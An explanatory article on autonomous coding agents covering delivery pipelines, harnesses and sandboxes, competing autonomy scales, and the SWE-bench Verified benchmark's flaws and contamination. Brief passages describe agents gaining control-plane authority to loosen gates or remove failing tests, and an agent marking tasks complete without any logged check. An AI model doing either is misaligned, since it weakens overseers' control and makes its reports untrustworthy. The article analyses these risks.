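# Autonomous coding agents from issue to deployment: how far they work alone and how that is measured

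## The steps from a reported fault to a running fix, and who decides at each

A coding agent is a large language model (an AI system that produces text, including program code) that works in a loop with tools, reading files, editing code and running commands until it stops. *The End of Code Review* (2026) defines the term similarly and lists as examples Codex from OpenAI, Claude Code from Anthropic, the research system SWE-agent and the commercial product Devin. Companies and open-source projects use coding agents for repairs and new features that programmers would otherwise write by hand. Writing the code is one part, in the middle, of a longer job that begins when somebody notices a fault in the software and ends when the corrected version is running and stays up.

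A small fault might be an invoice with the wrong date. A shop in Toronto makes a sale at 8 p.m. on 3 March, but the invoice is dated 4 March. The billing software stores times in Coordinated Universal Time, which is five hours ahead of Toronto in winter, and prints the date without converting it to local time.

### From the issue to the rollback

The shopkeeper complains, and someone at the billing company files an *issue*, a written report of a fault or a request for a change. A person then decides whether this is a fault (some accountants might want universal time) and whether it needs attention this week. In an open-source project, that person is a *maintainer*, who has the right to accept or refuse changes. In a company, it is more often a team lead or product manager.

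The developer who takes the issue then diagnoses it. She reproduces the wrong date on her own machine, traces it to a line of code and writes a *patch*, a proposed set of changes. She makes the decisions up to this point, and they are not trivial even for a date. A sound patch looks up the shop's time zone. A patch that simply subtracts five hours would give the right date on 3 March but could give the wrong one in July, when Toronto is only four hours behind UTC and a sale at half past midnight would be recorded on the previous day.

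She also writes tests, short programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. Most projects run all their tests automatically on every proposed change, a practice called *continuous integration* (CI). *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) reports that about one in four of these runs fails, most often because of a failing test. The team has already chosen which tests a change must pass, so nobody makes a decision at this point. If all the tests use dates in January, both the five-hour patch and the sound one pass.

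The developer then opens a *pull request*, which submits the patch to the project and keeps the discussion and test results with it. Another developer reviews the patch, and someone with permission *merges* (accepts) it into the project's main code. Review is the best-known *approval gate*, a point where work cannot continue until a person or an automatic check allows it.

*Deployment* puts the merged code into the running system that customers use. In many companies a release manager still picks the day. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had largely automated this stage by 2020, according to an account by its engineer Clare Liguori, reprinted in the company's comments to the US standards institute NIST (AWS, 2021). At AWS, a team member must approve every change before the merge, and nobody looks at the code after that. The pipeline builds the software, runs it in several test environments and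 releases it to "one box", a single machine or similarly small unit that handles at most a tenth of a region's requests. It waits at least an hour, releases the software to one region, waits at least twelve more hours, and completes the worldwide release in four or five working days. Throughout, it monitors error rates, delays and processor load. If an alarm goes off, the pipeline performs a *rollback*, returning the system to its earlier version, often before the engineer on call has started to respond.

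None of those alarms would catch the five-hour patch. A service that prints wrong dates looks healthy if it responds quickly and raises no errors, so the July fault would come back months later as a new issue. The reviewers' checklist at AWS matters here because it covers the tests for the change, whether existing monitoring will cover it, and whether the team could undo it.

People make their decisions in such a pipeline beforehand, when they set the alarm thresholds, the waiting times and the hours in which a deployment may start. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of authority that an agent might have. *Data-plane authority* is power to act within a delivery pipeline, for instance to write the patch that fixes the invoice or to rerun a test. *Control-plane authority* is power to change the pipeline's own rules and gates, for instance to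 loosen an alarm threshold so that the agent's fix can go out. In the research prototypes and publicly documented products that Barnes and colleagues examined, people kept the decision to merge, and no agent could change deployment policies or approval gates without a person's approval.

### How a coding agent works

When a coding agent is given the invoice issue, the developer's part of the job is done by a model exchanging messages with an ordinary program around it, which engineers call the *harness* or *scaffold*. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model the task, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool, such as a search for the words "invoice date". If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to everything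 that went before and queries the model again. The model may then request to open a file, edit a line and run the tests, one step at a time. If a test fails, the result becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next step. A single task can take hundreds of rounds.

The agents' tools are ordinary. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source agents and found that every agent that let the model choose its next action could read, search, edit and execute code, though one split these abilities into 37 separate actions. Eleven of the 13 combined several kinds of loop, such as generating, testing and repairing a patch, or starting over after a failed attempt. Very little of this machinery seems strictly necessary. Mini-SWE-agent, a research system of roughly a hundred lines, gives the model only a command line, and Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues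 (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, note that its reported scores are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger.

A program that can run any command can also delete the wrong directory or send a password to a stranger. Many harnesses therefore confine the agent to an isolated workspace, or *sandbox*. On Linux, Codex can cut off the network and make the file system read-only except for chosen folders. Bolin points out that this protection covers only the command tool that Codex itself supplies, so tools from other sources need their own safeguards. Of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues analyzed, some build elaborate sandboxes and some leave isolation to the user. One, Pi, omits it on principle, because a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

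The loop usually ends when the model sends a message without requesting another tool. That message may be a report of a finished repair or a question, and neither establishes that the invoice now shows the right date. Some harnesses also set limits. Google's Gemini CLI stops after 100 turns by default, and mini-SWE-agent has caps on steps, cost and time, while Pi has no cap. OpenCode leaves the decision to the user after three identical tool calls in a row. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, rejects a final answer if the agent has changed code without checking it afterwards.

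### Capability, permission and practice

"Autonomous" can describe a coding agent's *capability* (what it can do alone), its *permission* (what its owners allow it to do alone), or its *practice* (what it does alone in use). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow closely from capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates the two on separate scales, so that an assessment of what an agent can do informs but does not settle the decision about what it may do. In Gemini CLI, for example, the same model can be set to only read and plan, to require approval for each tool call, to edit freely but require approval for commands, or to run everything without asking.

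Claude Code in early 2026 shows how capability, permission and practice can differ. The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models behind it, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. By default, the user had to approve each action. A turn runs from the moment the agent begins work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found in usage records that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and only one in a thousand ran longer than about 42 minutes.

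The ratio of METR's five hours to Claude Code's 45 seconds does not measure unused autonomy. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and a model may finish the same work much faster. METR also tested models in an idealized setting with no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas in everyday use Claude Code stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. Anthropic acknowledges both differences and still concludes that users give models less autonomy than they could handle. Its better evidence for this is that the longest turns grew steadily between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jump when a new model came out, as one would expect if users' habits and the product were changing as well as the models' ability.

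### Why the whole is harder than its parts

Suppose an agent had permission to do everything on the invoice, and count five steps: find the cause, write a sound patch, get it through the tests and merged, deploy it, and keep it running without a rollback. Suppose too that each step succeeds 95% of the time, given that everything before it has succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

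An agent that looks nearly reliable at each step still fails on almost a quarter of jobs. To complete 95% of jobs, it would have to succeed at each step about 99% of the time. These figures are illustrative, as are those in the table, which shows how second attempts change the overall success rate.

| Illustrative assumption | Chance that all five steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 95% per step, one attempt | 77% |
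| 99% per step, one attempt | 95% |
| 95% per step, every failure noticed, one fresh attempt | 99% |
| 95% per step, half of failures noticed, one fresh attempt | 88% |
| 95% per step, second attempt fails whenever the first did | 77% |

So retries can recover nearly all of the loss if something detects the failure and the second attempt differs enough to succeed. If every test uses a date in January, the five-hour patch passes them all and nothing detects the failure. An agent that misread the issue may well misread it on the retry and fail again.

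The table does not show that checks also expose failed repairs. If a reviewer rejects the five-hour patch, or someone rolls it back, the invoice is still as wrong as it was before. The share of finished repairs does not rise, but somebody now knows about a failure that would otherwise have reached customers unnoticed.

Further work on a patch does not always improve it, either. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) recorded about 6,000 runs of eight openly available models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues with tests hidden from the agent, and scored the patch at intermediate points of each run. The model they studied most, Qwen3.6-27B, ran 18 further commands after its own tests first passed. In mini-SWE-agent, 80–87% of those runs ended with the same patch it had when the tests passed. They show that the loss from stopping early is the product of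 three quantities: how often the stopping rule applies, how often the patch would have changed afterwards, and how many more of those changes repair the patch than break it. For Qwen3.6-27B, the loss was 0.3 percentage points of solved issues in mini-SWE-agent but 2.8 in SWE-agent, where the patch changed after a pass four times as often. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early gave better results.

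### Repairnator and the agents that followed

Repairnator, a program that French and Swedish researchers ran in 2017 and 2018, is a real example to compare with the invented one. It watched open-source Java projects for failed CI runs, tried to reproduce each failure on its own machines and then ran three repair programs, which searched for small edits that would make the failing test pass. It contained no language model. *How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* (Urli and Seinturier, 2018) reports 11,523 test failures from 1,609 projects in the first long run. *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2018) reports that the system reproduced 3,551 of these failures, about 31%, and found patches for 15 of those, about 0.4%. None of the patches was useful, because either a developer had already fixed the fault or the patch passed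 the tests by coincidence, much as the five-hour patch would.

The second run, in the first half of 2018, went better. From 6,173 failures, Repairnator produced twelve patches that the team thought worth proposing, and maintainers merged five. The first was for a build of the mapping software GeoWebCache that failed on 12 January at 12:30. Repairnator picked up the failure at 1:08 and had a patch at 1:18. A member of the research team approved the patch at 1:35. The project's developer merged it with the comment "Weird, I thought I already fixed this" at 2:10, less than two hours after the build failed.

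Two people therefore had to approve each patch before it entered the project's code, and the second did not know that a program was involved. Monperrus and colleagues had submitted the patches under the name of an invented junior engineer, Luc Esape, because earlier work suggested that developers judge a machine's contributions more harshly than a colleague's. They disclosed the identity afterwards. The arrangement still caused a problem at another project, Eclipse Ditto, which accepted changes only from contributors who had signed a licence agreement, something a program cannot do. The researchers wondered whether the operator, the programmer or the designer of the repair method should be responsible for the patch.

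Later repair systems such as RepairAgent let a language model direct the search for a fix, but people still decided whether to merge it. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected pull requests by the commercial agents that followed: Devin (from December 2024), Claude Code (from February 2025), Codex (from May 2025), Cursor and GitHub's coding agent. They describe the developer as setting goals and permissions and reviewing the final changes, while the agent reads the code, plans, edits, tests and submits.

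The larger difference from Repairnator is in the first step. Repairnator needed a failing test, both to detect a fault and to confirm that it was fixed. The invoice fault breaks no test, so Repairnator would never have detected it. An agent of 2025 can start from the shopkeeper's complaint, but it has to work out from a sentence or two of English what a correct date would be.

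## Scales that rank how autonomous a coding agent is

Repairnator started work without being asked, whereas a commercial agent of 2025 can attempt a far wider range of issues but usually waits for someone to assign one. Which of the two is more autonomous depends on whether autonomy means starting the work unprompted or handling a wider range of it. Researchers, companies and individual engineers have published many scales for ranking such systems, and the scales differ in what they measure.

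People were ranking automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. The scale runs from level 1, where a person makes and carries out every decision, to level 10, where the computer acts alone and informs the person only if it decides to. The best-known successor is J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE, which sorts driving automation from Level 0 (the human does everything) to Level 5 (the car can drive anywhere). All Hands AI, the company behind the open-source agent OpenDevin, modeled its own levels on J3016. Dan Shapiro also adapted the standard to programming, and his levels, which Willison (2026) summarized, range from "spicy autocomplete" to a "dark" software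 factory.

### What rises with the level

*Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) develops the comparison with cars in more detail. Its levels rise as the software becomes able to act on broader instructions. At Level 1 the software predicts the next few words a programmer would type, and at Level 2 it writes a function from a description. At Level 3 it turns a technical goal, such as "add a caching layer", into a plan of changes across the code and its documentation. A Level 4 system would accept a standing mandate in one speciality, such as "ensure the reliability of the payment service", and work out the goals for itself. A Level 5 system would do this in any field. Hassan and colleagues write that Level 5 does not yet exist and that Devin, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Jules aim for Level 3.

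SAE's levels for cars also depend on who takes over when the automation cannot cope, and in a Level 3 car the driver must be ready to intervene. Hassan and colleagues repeat that rule for cars but set no matching rule for software, so an agent that merges its own patches and one that waits for a reviewer can both be at Level 3. They also use "autonomy" in two senses, first for the capacity to set one's own goals, which a Level 3 agent lacks, and later for the capacity to devise one's own plan for a goal somebody else has set, which a Level 3 agent may well have.

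*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, ranks agents of all kinds by the user's role. At L1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and asks the agent to do parts of it. At L2 the user is a *collaborator*, and both user and agent can plan and do tasks. At L3 the agent leads and the user is a *consultant*, who can comment but may be unable to edit the work directly. At L4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is blocked or needs consent for a consequential step. At L5 the user is an *observer*, who can read a log and use an emergency off-switch. When fixing the invoice fault, an L3 agent would ask which time zone the date should follow, whereas an L4 agent would choose the shop's and ask the developer to confirm.

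The word "consultant" refers to the human on one scale and to the AI on another. At L3 of the Feng scale, the human advises the AI. Level 2 of a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues is "AI as a consultant", where the AI advises the human, and only when the human calls on it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, sets the two side by side. A buyer told that a product works "at consultant level" would have to ask whether the AI or the human gives the advice.

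This scale has been the most widely used of those here. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 30 prominent agents, including Claude Code and Codex, based on public documents, websites and demonstrations, without experiments on the agents' behaviour. Most agents covered a range of levels. A chat product could be at L1 in ordinary conversation and anywhere from L3 to L5 in its "deep research" mode. HubSpot's Breeze, which lets companies build agents for office work, was at L1 to L3 while the customer designed the agent and at L5 once the agent ran on automatic triggers.

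*Five levels of AI coding agent autonomy* (Holkeri, 2026) ranks coding agents by how much work they do before coming back for feedback. Holkeri is a product manager at Swarmia, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and the levels are meant to help in choosing tools. Level 1 is autocomplete, and Level 2 is a conversation in which the developer steers throughout. At Level 3, the "task agent", the developer hands over a task and returns to a pull request. Holkeri's rule of thumb for this level is whether the developer could create that pull request from a phone. A Level 4 agent finds its own tasks within a standing objective, but this does not give it permission to merge its changes. Holkeri's example is Uber's FlakyGuard, which picks up tests that pass and fail unpredictably. Over six months it took in 1,115 such tests and produced fixes for 380, of which 197 were merged, each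 with a developer's approval. At Level 5, many agents coordinate with one another.

Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, break autonomy into four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to divide it into smaller tasks, to start new tasks, and to change the collaboration itself (who takes part, how work flows, which constraints apply). Their levels run from AL0 to AL4. A tool at AL0 has no authority, and one at AL1 can only suggest. AL2 adds carrying out assigned tasks, AL3 adds dividing and starting them, and AL4 adds changing the collaboration. The level belongs to a situation, which they write as

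AutonomyLevel = f(Task, Context, CollaborationPattern),

so the same agent can be at AL3 on one job and AL1 on the next.

Hasan and colleagues call the four kinds of authority complete and non-redundant. But four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible combinations of answers, and the five levels use only four of them, since AL0 and AL1 differ only in whether the tool may make suggestions. Dependabot, a widely used program that finds outdated software components and opens pull requests to update them, starts tasks and carries them out by fixed rules. It doesn't need to divide them, so it has more authority than AL2 allows and less than AL3 includes. Hasan and colleagues illustrated the scheme on one tool, which drafts and ranks software requirements, and did not test it on a coding agent.

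All these scales describe what an agent does or may do. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes levels that an agent has to earn for each class of task, by building a record that meets the evidence required. The agent would lose a level automatically if later tests or production data pushed a measure past its threshold, for instance after a model upgrade. At L0 the agent may only propose code. At L1 it edits files with a person's approval, and at L2 it hands back finished edits without approval of each step. L3 covers several sessions and sub-agents that build on each other's work, and L4 covers merging and deploying within a policy.

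To assess current agents, Khan and K S analyzed 45 working sessions of one developer with GitHub Copilot's agent between April and October 2026. In an estimated 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code, no check followed the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing, and for 186 of them the log contained no check between the edit and the mark. The remaining 42% of completion claims had some evidence behind them, well below the 95% that Khan and K S propose for L3. The 42% includes checks that may have failed, because the prototype records only that a check ran, and it misses any testing the developer did by hand. The component that would use these measurements to enforce the levels is planned but not yet built.

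| Scale | Levels | What rises | Merging and deployment | How far tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassan and colleagues | 0–5 | Breadth of the instruction | Outside the definition | Four products, matched to Level 3 by judgment |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | L1–L5 | Independence from the user | Can count as consequential steps that need approval | 30 agents, rated from public documents |
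| Holkeri | 1–5 | Work done before returning for feedback | Outside the definition | Examples only |
| Hasan and colleagues | AL0–AL4 | Four kinds of authority | No separate place | One requirements tool |
| Khan and K S | L0–L4 | Permission, with the evidence to justify it | Enter at L4 | Baselines from one developer, levels not enforced |

### Power over the pipeline's own rules

Barnes and colleagues separate data-plane authority, such as writing a patch, from control-plane authority, which is power over the pipeline's own rules. They do so because a bad patch spoils only one change, and the tests or the reviewer may still stop it, whereas an agent that can remove a failing test from the required list changes what every later patch must pass. They argue that the main problem in automating delivery is *authority transfer*, meaning which decisions people hand to agents, under what limits,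 and how people can take them back.

They looked at research prototypes and commercial products. The prototypes included Repairnator, RepairAgent and ChatRepair, which repairs faults through repeated attempts, using test results as feedback. The products included agents from GitHub, GitLab, Amazon and Google, and tools from Nx, Datadog and Gitar that monitor a pipeline and propose a repair when a build fails.

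Barnes and colleagues found that none of these systems let an agent change the pipeline's rules without a person's approval. However, they chose examples rather than attempting a systematic review, and for commercial products they relied on the vendors' own documents, which they warn may be incomplete or coloured by marketing. Their survey would miss a company that had given an agent more power over a private pipeline. The systems they reviewed relied on pull-request approval, repository permissions and policy checks to restrain the agent. None used formal verification of the agent's behaviour or built-in limits independent of its surroundings, so giving an agent power over these safeguards would loosen the only restraints on it.

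Barnes and colleagues worry that this could happen gradually. A team lets an agent write patches, then edit workflow definitions, then adjust deployment thresholds. Each extension looks reasonable at the time, but after enough of them the agent in effect decides what customers receive. An agent can also cross the boundary in an ordinary pull request, because many projects keep their pipeline's rules in files beside the code. A reviewer who approves a pull request that edits a gate has approved a control-plane change, perhaps without noticing.

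Of the five scales, only the AL0–AL4 scheme has a separate dimension for this kind of authority, because changing "applicable constraints" is part of changing the collaboration. On the other four, an agent could gain this authority without moving up a level.

### Scoring an agent by its code, or by the help it needs

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to assess an agent's autonomy from the code of its harness. They rated each of five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. The two impact attributes are what actions the agent can take and how far its environment confines it. The three oversight attributes are whether the exchanges between agents have a fixed course or a limit, how often the agent consults a person, and what record it leaves.

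The method relies on settings that a rater can look up. In AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, `human_input_mode` can be "always", "terminate" or "never". An agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step and scores lower than one set to "never". Leaving code execution on also raises the score. An agent that runs inside a Docker container, which shields the host machine, gets a middle score if the developer has also configured its web browsing.

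Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications this way. Eight scored higher for actions, seven ran in unconfined environments, and seven never consulted the user. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, which suggests that whoever writes the defaults considerably influences how much freedom agents get. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default and let its agent run code outside the container.

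Inspecting an agent's code costs little and avoids running an agent that may be harmful. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that it misses behaviour that appears only in a complex environment, adjustments the agent makes in response to its user, and the effect of earlier actions on later ones. They ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click, and conclude that it may depend on which actions come before the approval. The approval setting alone can't answer that question. For coding agents, inspection also misses most rules that a developer must approve a merge, because these are usually set in the repository's settings on GitHub or a similar service, not in the agent's code.

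Feng, McDonald and Zhang object that code leaves out the exchanges between user and agent, which they see as the substance of autonomy. They propose an *assisted evaluation*, in which the tester chooses a required success rate and first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. An agent that reaches that rate is at L5. Otherwise, the tester repeats the tasks while giving approvals, as an L4 user would, then adds advice, and keeps increasing the help until the agent reaches the required rate. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to do so.

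This fits awkwardly with Feng, McDonald and Zhang's own definition, which treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. An agent might fail the unassisted round because its designer made it stop for approval or because it cannot do the work. In both cases it would be rated L4 if it could finish the task with approvals alone. A reader might be able to find the reason in the tester's log, but could not infer it from the level. They present the procedure as a sketch and report no trial of it.

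### One agent on three scales

Suppose the billing company sets up an agent that takes any issue with a certain label, writes a patch and opens a pull request. Changes to the help pages alone merge automatically once the tests pass. A developer must approve everything else. A support clerk labels two issues, one about the wrong invoice date and one about a help page that explains invoice dates badly.

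| Scale | Invoice patch | Help page |
|---|---|---|
| Hassan and colleagues | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | L4 | L5 |
| Khan and K S, by what the agent may do | L2 | L4 |
| Khan and K S, by the evidence collected | L0 | L0 |

Both jobs are at Level 3 on Hassan and colleagues' scale, because in both the agent turns a defined goal into a set of changes. The level does not depend on who merges those changes.

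On the Feng scale, the level depends heavily on whether someone must consent to the merge. The agent works on the invoice alone until it needs the developer's consent, so the developer is an approver and the level is L4. If the developer sends comments and the agent revises the patch, the developer acts more like a consultant, and L3 would be defensible. Nobody has to consent to the help page change, so it is L5, unless a chance to object before the merge counts as involvement. But the scale defines the user as whoever issued the request. In both cases that is the clerk, who only observes, so the invoice is L4 only if the developer also counts as a user.

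Khan and K S grade autonomy by class of task, so one agent can have different levels for different tasks. The agent edits code and hands it back without approval of each step, as at L2, although here the developer reviews every patch and not only the doubtful ones. It also merges help pages under a policy, which belongs to L4. But these levels also require evidence, and even L1 requires a reliable record of which edits took effect and how many went unchecked. The billing company has collected no such evidence, so the agent would qualify only for L0 and has permissions that it would not have under this scheme.

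A small change to the arrangement can alter the level on one scale but not on another. If the company drops the developer's approval, the invoice patch rises from L4 to L5 on the Feng scale and, judged by permission, from L2 to L4 in *Soei*, but it stays at Level 3 on Hassan and colleagues' scale. If the agent instead starts choosing issues from the backlog, it moves from 3 to 4 on Holkeri's scale without gaining any power to merge. If it can edit the rule that defines a help page, it has control-plane authority, because it could add the folder of invoice templates to the list and merge those unreviewed as well. This last change is probably the most dangerous of the three, but it does not necessarily change the level on Hassan and colleagues' scale or Holkeri's.

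### Whether one number is enough

A scale must place any two agents at the same level or one above the other, which is difficult when each has authority the other lacks. One agent may start its own work but must follow a fixed procedure, while another waits for an assignment but plans as it likes. Ranking them requires deciding which authority matters more, and the scales differ on this. Holkeri puts teams of agents at the top, while Khan and K S put them below a single agent that may merge and deploy.

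In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) makes a similar complaint about a popular scale by the engineer Steve Yegge, which runs from using no AI to building one's own system for managing agents. Osmani argues that it mixes how far one agent may go with how well a person coordinates many. Osmani separates these into two axes, agency and orchestration, but still combines them into six levels, with orchestration entering only near the top. Osmani adds that a good day of engineering involves several of those levels. Some schemes grade something else. The AI Codebase Maturity Model grades a project, and Anthropic's usage study scores single actions from 1 to 10.

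Survey evidence suggests that developers do not think in terms of one level either. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work, and sorted 1,535 answers from 448 people onto a five-level scale of who decides and who acts. The median answer was L3, where the AI produces the work but a person must approve it before it takes effect. About a quarter of the answers were at L4, where a person may veto the work but does not have to review it, or L5, where no person is involved. The median was L2, where the AI may suggest but the developer does the work, for design and planning and for human-facing work such as mentoring. The odds of accepting a higher level were 67% greater for testing, review and security work than for development.

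Accepted autonomy varied even more between developers than between tasks. The kind of work, the developers' feelings about it and their measured traits together explained about 7% of the variation, and adding a personal baseline for each developer to the statistical model raised that to 49%. A single autonomy level would therefore describe few of them. All of the developers worked at Microsoft, which encourages AI use, and the survey recorded what they would accept, which may differ from what they allow in their daily work.

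A higher level does not mean a better agent either. Holkeri, whose company would presumably gain from wider use of agents, says so in the title of the piece and recommends Level 2 for work where "done" is hard to specify. Feng, McDonald and Zhang note that small errors can compound when nobody intervenes, but also that users can spoil work too complex for them to follow if they do intervene. Osmani would set the level by how soon a team would notice a mistake, how cleanly the team could undo it and what would show that the work was right. By those criteria, an agent can be given far more autonomy to rewrite payment code with strong tests and an easy rollback than to write documentation with no authoritative text to check it against. This counts against the billing company's rule, because the company merges help pages unread and no test will fail if one gives the wrong time zone.

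Defenders of a shared scale reply, fairly, that people need some common shorthand, however rough. A buyer comparing two products that are both advertised as autonomous learns something from knowing that one stops for approval and the other has no way to. Cihon and colleagues want measured levels to inform security requirements and decisions about who is liable. The ARC framework cites SAE's driving levels as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for both regulation and industry practice. It adopts the Feng levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

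Attaching conditions to each level, as the driving scale does, could make the shorthand safer. A Level 4 car drives itself only within a stated area or in certain weather. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose *autonomy certificates* that would set similar conditions for agents. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate when any of these changed. A regulator would learn much more from a certificate of "L4 for invoice code, L5 for help pages, with this model and these repository rules" than from "L4".

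Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out that an L4 agent which needs only a simple approval may be about as risky as an L5 agent which needs none. A regulator who attached lighter duties to L4 would therefore reward companies for adding an approval step that somebody completes without reading what they are approving. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover the quality of the approval as well as whether it happens, and none of the five scales measures that quality.

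### Whether different raters would agree

A regulator or buyer also needs a scale on which two competent people would give the same agent the same level. None of the five scales in the comparison comes with a test in which independent raters assigned levels to the same coding agents.

The trial by Cihon and colleagues comes closest to testing whether raters agree on an agent's level of autonomy, though it scored five attributes and no overall level. Agreement was 0.64 overall on Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. It was 0.67 for how agents' exchanges run, 0.65 for human involvement, 0.47 for the record an agent leaves, and only 0.30 for its actions. Raters found it hard to establish what an agent can do because developers had added their own tools and frameworks, whose capabilities the standard settings did not show. These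 figures are rough because the trial covered ten applications and used three raters.

Staufer and colleagues had a second annotator review every entry in the AI Agent Index and settled disagreements over 37 of 1,350 entries by discussion. Annotators are less likely to disagree when one reviews the other's answer than when they answer separately, and most of the entries were not about autonomy.

Choudhuri and colleagues report much higher agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Two researchers and a panel of three language models each classified answers from a sample of 67 developers, using explicit rules about phrases that signal refusal, approval or a veto. So raters can consistently apply a scale based on who decides and who acts to short written statements. The level is nearly explicit in a statement such as "AI may write the code but I approve it". The billing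 company's agent is harder to rate because a rater would have to decide whether its permissions, its merge rule or the reviewer who sometimes sends comments should count before choosing between L3, L4 and L5.

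## Tests scored by machine: issue benchmarks and time horizons

Two raters may disagree about whether the billing company's agent belongs at L3 or L4, but they can run a test to see whether its patch passes. Much of the evidence on what coding agents can do comes from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks that a computer scores. The best known, SWE-bench, reuses bugs that people have already fixed.

### How a past issue becomes a test

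SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes how its makers built it. They collected merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They separated each pull request into the developer's repair, called the *gold patch*, and the tests. Then they restored the project to its state just before the repair. The agent receives this earlier code and the text of the issue, and has to write a patch without seeing the gold patch or the tests used to score its work.

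Those tests fall into two groups. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass after the repair. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass before the repair and must still pass after it, so they catch patches that break working code. The agent solves a task only if every test in both groups passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

If the billing software were one of the twelve projects, the agent would get the shopkeeper's complaint and the code as it was that week. A fail-to-pass test might create a Toronto sale at 8 p.m. on 3 March and check that the invoice shows that date. A pass-to-pass test might check that a shop in Reykjavik, which is on universal time all year, still gets correct dates. The scoring is automatic, but the person who made the original repair decided what counts as correct when she wrote the tests. She wrote them to guard her own repair and wasn't thinking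 of using them to judge other people's.

Many of the original tasks turned out to be unfair for that reason. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 of the original tasks, and in August 2024 it published the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then quoted scores on it in most major model releases for about a year and a half.

The tasks in Verified were small. Its reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need under 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Three of the 500 would take more than four hours. The gold patches for the quickest group changed five lines on average. The time estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers repair four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, the repairs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain attribute the small size to how the tasks were selected, since pull requests that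 come with tests tend to fix isolated bugs, and the expert review then removed issues with vague descriptions. Nearly half the tasks came from one project, the web framework Django.

A score also depends on the harness as much as on the model. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model in a harness called Agentless, but Brand and Denain got 33% from the same model with their own tools, partly because some models often failed to call those tools correctly.

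### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Either the models had stopped improving at this kind of work or the remaining tasks were flawed. OpenAI blamed the tasks in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and said it would stop reporting the score.

OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. One task is to add support for type annotations to a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original developer chose and that does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. Another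 task describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed the tests for the other two.

That share of the 138 tasks is about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated from a smaller check that 5% to 10% of tasks were invalid. The best model scored 80.9%, which means it failed about 95 tasks, so faulty tasks could account for most of its failures.

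Faulty tasks could not be the whole explanation, because models solved some of them too. This pointed to OpenAI's second reason, *contamination*. The twelve projects are public and widely discussed, so their repairs end up in the text on which companies train models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue did not ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's later release notes.

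To test the extent of contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to fifteen turns, varying the prompts to draw out memorized details. All three models could reproduce the gold patch or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the fix.

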